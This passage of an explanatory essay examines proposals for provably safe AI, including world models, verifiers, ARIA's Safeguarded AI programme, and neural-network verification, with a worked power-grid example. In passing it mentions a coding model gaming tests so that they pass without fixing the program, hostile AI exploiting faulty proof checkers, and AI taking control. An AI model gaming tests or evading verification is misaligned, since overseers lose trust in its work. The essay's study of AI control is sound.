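| World model | None, only assumptions buried in the training data | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people want, in every situation |
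| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network or its outputs meet the specification. The proposal is therefore for a safe system that contains an untrusted model, much as seL4 can contain an untrusted copy of Linux.

### A controller for a small power grid

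Suppose the frequency of an island's power grid must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. A neural network reads the frequency once a second and sets how much power a large battery supplies or absorbs, up to 10 megawatts either way.

Let x be the frequency's distance from 50 hertz, u the power from the battery (negative when it is charging) and d the surplus from the rest of the grid. With invented numbers, the engineers' world model might be:

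x′ = x + 0.02(u + d), where d can be anything from −8 to 8

Here x′ is the value of x one second later. The model allows for any d in the range at any moment and doesn't predict what customers will do. The specification is that x must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier has to consider only one step, because if every permitted x leads to a permitted x′ whatever d is, a grid that starts within the limits will stay there. Staying within the limits is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. The frequency after a step is highest when d is 8, so the network must satisfy x + 0.02(u + 8) ≤ 0.5, or u ≤ 17 − 50x. It is lowest when d is −8, which gives u ≥ −17 − 50x. The verifier must prove that the network's output meets both conditions for every x from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.5, for instance, the battery has to absorb at least 8 megawatts. The simple rule u = −20x meets both conditions.

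This guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If a power station breaks down and leaves a shortfall of 12 megawatts when x is already −0.5, even the battery's full output can't stop x from falling to −0.54. The model also leaves out the battery's charge, so the proof would assume that a flat battery could still supply 10 megawatts. The engineers could allow for shortfalls of 12 megawatts, but then no controller could pass the check until the island bought a bigger battery.

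Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that checks whether events still fit the world model, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if they don't. On the island, the backup might disconnect some customers. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that is proved safe will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes one second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for a day and almost zero for a year, though the real grid might do much better.

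### Software that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious plan, which they call the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Under their plan, AI would discover knowledge and algorithms, then turn them into ordinary software with a proof that it is safe. Hardware would check the proof before running the software.

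They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The processors in data centres would not run an AI program without a safety proof. A DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus's genes, and drones would not fly. The rules built into such hardware could change only through a fixed procedure, such as a vote.

The attraction is that nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement. But it might get a faulty proof checker to accept one, as happened with Lean in July 2026, and a hostile AI would have good reason to look for such faults.

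Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software in use would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. Their plan would therefore replace today's models instead of making them safe. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

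Addition is an easy case because everyone knows what the right program looks like. Nobody has extracted a comparable program from a model that writes essays or gives medical advice. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can convert all its own knowledge into code. In that case, the safety method might not be available until after the system it was meant to control has been built.

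### What ARIA's programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first led. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

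ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, which had a budget of £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, and turned to cybersecurity.

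ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for that change. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. The case for them rested on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved. In her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

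The £18 million funded tools for modelling systems and checking proofs, which ARIA wants large numbers of AI agents to use. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages these tools will use. Some of those projects had ended by September 2026 and others were still running. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their work mathematically.

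ARIA now wants teams to use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each result. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA promised on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to name the first cybersecurity teams "in the coming months".

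This is close to DARPA's HACMS programme, but with AI writing the proofs. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The approach is a sensible way to protect infrastructure from AI-assisted hackers. But it verifies software that AI writes, and ARIA has not yet demonstrated a gatekeeper that keeps a powerful AI system safe in the physical world. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

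Others who work on these ideas have also scaled back their aims. In late 2025 the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (for "guaranteed safe AI") changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues but found it "very scifi", and expected more from easier and less controversial work. He also thought the word "guarantee" was misleading, because the approach should be one imperfect layer of protection among several.

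### What can be proved about a neural network?

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks directly. A typical network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, replaces negative totals with zero (a step called ReLU), and repeats this through many layers.

Suppose a tiny network computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), then outputs y = h₁ + h₂, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. A quick method works out the range of each number in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so it concludes that y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the claim. The method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive.

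A verification tool can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is zero or less, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need a split like this. Forty such ReLUs could produce about a trillion cases. Modern tools avoid most splits by calculating tighter ranges, but no known method is fast for every network.

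In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an early tool of this kind on experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network would not report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Tools have improved greatly since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. A tool called α,β-CROWN won it every year from 2021 to 2025. The test problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

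The properties proved for networks of that size are very narrow. A tool may prove that a classifier will give one particular photograph the same label after any tiny change to its pixels, or after changes to only a few of them. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover any other photograph.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a controller will make a system settle after a disturbance. On the island grid, if the rest of the grid is in balance, the rule u = −20x gives x′ = 0.6x. So x² falls by 64% every second, which proves that the frequency returns to 50 hertz. A quantity that keeps falling like this is called a Lyapunov function. When a system is too complicated for people to find a Lyapunov function themselves, they can train a second neural network to act as one and then check that it works.

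Ammann is counting on such "neural certificates" because checking one is far easier than finding it. She thinks a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. Most published examples of verified neural controllers involve much simpler systems, such as pendulums and basic models of drones.

Leading AI companies don't usually publish the size of their models, but some openly released language models have about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. A faster verifier would not be enough to prove such models safe, because "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder to express as a condition on a network's outputs than "the label stays the same." A language model also feeds each word it produces back in as input, so a verifier would have to follow the consequences through thousands of steps.

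### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. The rule could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. For instance, if a company judged a medical chatbot by the number of complaints, the chatbot might learn to reassure patients who should see a doctor.

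One reply is to start with properties that people can define. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and DNA machines that can't make certain pathogens. Another is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. A rule that a car must not hit anything is much easier to state than a precise definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, which is hard to write.

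These replies work for limited tasks, but they don't extend to proving that a machine can't make anything dangerous. A machine could provably reject every sequence on a list of forbidden pathogens and still make a slightly altered virus that was just as deadly. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to cover such cases with a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that building this model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That timescale is a guess, and AI is speeding up research, but nobody has a model close to what such a proof would need.

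Dalrymple and colleagues also say that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should be optimised for. This is only partly fair. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of individual answers, so nobody has to write down a general definition of a good answer. But without a written requirement, training can't provide a proof that the model meets it.

seL4 avoided most of this difficulty. Its specification is short and describes things such as threads, memory and capabilities, which its designers could define exactly. They never had to define harm to a person. Even the island grid raises questions that seL4 didn't, such as whose electricity the backup should cut off first. Ammann's programme includes research on how the people affected could help to make such choices.

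### How exact must the world model be?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on today's physics might no longer apply when physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate for ordinary conditions on Earth, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

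Incomplete knowledge of biology, people and machines is a more serious problem. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to be as simple as possible. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all more complicated than that one, and simulating it would also require knowing their condition at the start.

The proposal doesn't always require such detail. A world model can leave people's behaviour open, as the grid model does with customers, and require the system to be safe whatever they do within certain limits. This reflects the uncertainty about what people will do, but it can make the guarantee impossible to achieve, because almost any advice can lead to harm if the person who receives it might do anything.

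A cleverer reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI could take control from people only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. But the AI would need only one plan that worked, whereas the verifier's model must be accurate enough to rule out every harmful plan.

They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them visible. That is a real advantage, though it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate. A regulator could challenge the island's figure of 8 megawatts but can't easily challenge an assumption hidden in a model's training data.

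seL4's proof had to model only a processor and some memory, both documented by their manufacturers, yet Rowhammer and timing attacks exploited hardware behaviour that the model left out. Someone must also establish that a proof applies to the actual machine and not to a slightly different one, which Ammann lists as an open problem for her programme.

### Weights have no modules

seL4's developers shaped the whole kernel, including its memory management and its scheduler, so that they could prove things about it. Training a neural network produces billions of weights with no such structure. Someone reading the seL4 code can find the function that removes a thread from a queue. Nobody can open a language model and find the part that decides whether to tell the truth, at least not with the precision a proof needs.

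Researchers have begun to prove properties of very small models. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers, the same general type of network as today's language models. They had trained these models to pick the largest number from a short list. They found that a better understanding of how a model worked led to shorter proofs, but even on this task, a shorter proof tended to give a weaker guarantee.

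The proposals are mostly designed to work without looking inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to model the world than to understand the AI. A verifier can use the rules to check that a move is legal without analyzing how the program selected it.

Checking an AI's outputs works when an output has a precise meaning, as a chess move or a battery setting does. An AI could also write a program with a proof attached, and a checker could reject the program if the proof failed. A legal opinion or a conversation with a distressed teenager can't be checked this way, so people would still depend on how the model was trained.

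### Is alignment like computer security?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) needs the same habits of mind as computer security. In two dialogues published in 2017, he distinguished ordinary paranoia from what security experts call the security mindset. A paranoid programmer thinks of ways to steal a file of passwords and blocks each one, while a programmer with the security mindset changes the design so that safety rests on fewer assumptions, for example by storing only scrambled versions of the passwords that can't be used to log in.

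Yudkowsky argues that developers can't add this kind of security at the end. If a product's design depends on dozens of doubtful assumptions, an expert brought in just before launch can only patch the failures that people have already noticed. He expects patching to fail with AI too, because a more intelligent system will find options that its designers never considered. Tegmark and Omohundro also call for a security mindset, and for designs that would stay safe even if an AGI were trying to defeat them.

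Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who published a reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, thinks the comparison is misleading. He argues that security is difficult because intelligent attackers search for any flaw they can use, and a model in training doesn't normally have such an opponent. Treating the model itself as the opponent assumes that alignment has already failed. Pope also points out that neural networks tolerate changes that would break a rocket or a cipher. Researchers can remove whole layers from some networks, or average the weights of two related ones, and still have a working model.

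A partial answer to Pope is that training rewards a model for whatever the grading process scores highly, so any flaw in the grading can lead the model to exploit it even if nobody intends harm. A coding model might learn to make the tests pass without fixing the program. The result resembles that of an attack, although developers who notice it can correct the grading and retrain the model, while victims of a hacker usually can't undo the harm that way.

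Prompt injection is a security problem in the ordinary sense, because real attackers are looking for weaknesses. The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Training has made the newest models much more resistant, as Pope's view would predict, but not immune. The history of operating systems is of little help with the separate question of whether a model has acquired the goals its developers intended.

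### Would the history of operating systems repeat itself?

The comparison between secure operating systems and safe AI suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Safer designs for operating systems existed.
2. Established systems won anyway.
3. AI developers face the same pressures as the makers of operating systems.
4. AI that is safe by construction will therefore arrive late or stay in niches.

In one respect, the comparison with operating systems makes AI's position look better than it is. Safer operating systems existed. KeyKOS was in production by 1983, and anyone can download seL4. But a company that wanted to replace its general-purpose AI model with one guaranteed to be safe couldn't, because nobody has built one.

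Established systems won on PCs, servers and phones, but safer technology does sometimes succeed. Most web traffic was unencrypted for years. Encryption became normal after browser makers began to label unencrypted pages as insecure and certificates became free. The incumbents adopted encryption because it left their products largely unchanged. A change that replaced the product would face much more resistance.

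AI developers face only some of the same pressures. Incompatibility was the main reason ordinary computers didn't adopt capability systems, but it should matter less for AI. Language models take instructions in plain words, so a business can often switch to another company's model with modest changes to its own software.

A loss of ability is likely to matter more. EROS ran most basic operations about as fast as Linux or faster, whereas a system limited to actions that a verifier can approve would refuse much of what people now ask of AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports building verified tools but calls them uncompetitive as a substitute for general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the costs would fall over time, because developers could reuse a specification and a verifier for each new model, whereas they have to repeat tests. This is plausible for a power grid, where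 the frequency limits rarely change, but less so for a general assistant, which meets new situations every day.

AI companies may have the same weak incentives as the banker who turned down KeyKOS. If someone used a model to cause a disaster, most of the losses would fall on people outside the company.

Safer designs might be easier to get adopted in AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models. A regulator can supervise five companies more easily than five thousand, and those companies could agree on common rules. But a few companies also controlled the main operating systems, and they didn't adopt safer designs as a result. Supervision also becomes harder once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone with the right hardware can then run the model. The open release of risky models was one reason ARIA changed its plans.

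A legal requirement could override commercial pressure. Tegmark and Omohundro want to require AI developers to prove that potentially harmful systems are safe before deployment, as drug companies must for medicines. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would make AGI illegal unless its developers could at least give numerical limits on the risk. Drug companies can satisfy regulators with clinical trials, but no one knows how to calculate a credible limit for a general-purpose model. The law would therefore either ban such models or encourage developers to prove something easier and less useful. The American C2 rule had the latter effect on operating systems.

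Some people would welcome a ban. In 2025 the treaty team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development and enforce the halt by tracking AI chips. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* reports that the team admitted the political will for this did not yet exist.

Proofs are getting cheaper, which is a stronger reason to expect a different outcome, but only for some systems. Cheaper proofs make verified firewalls and grid controllers more affordable and could give them a larger market than seL4 ever had. They help much less with a general assistant, where the main obstacle is deciding what to prove.

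The argument's prediction of niche uses is therefore reasonable, at least for the next few years, because some narrow jobs have limits that people can write down and surroundings that they can model. Its prediction that general-purpose AI of this kind will arrive late can be correct only if such AI can be built at all. The history of operating systems can't show whether it can, because the designers of KeyKOS and seL4 could say exactly what their systems had to do.
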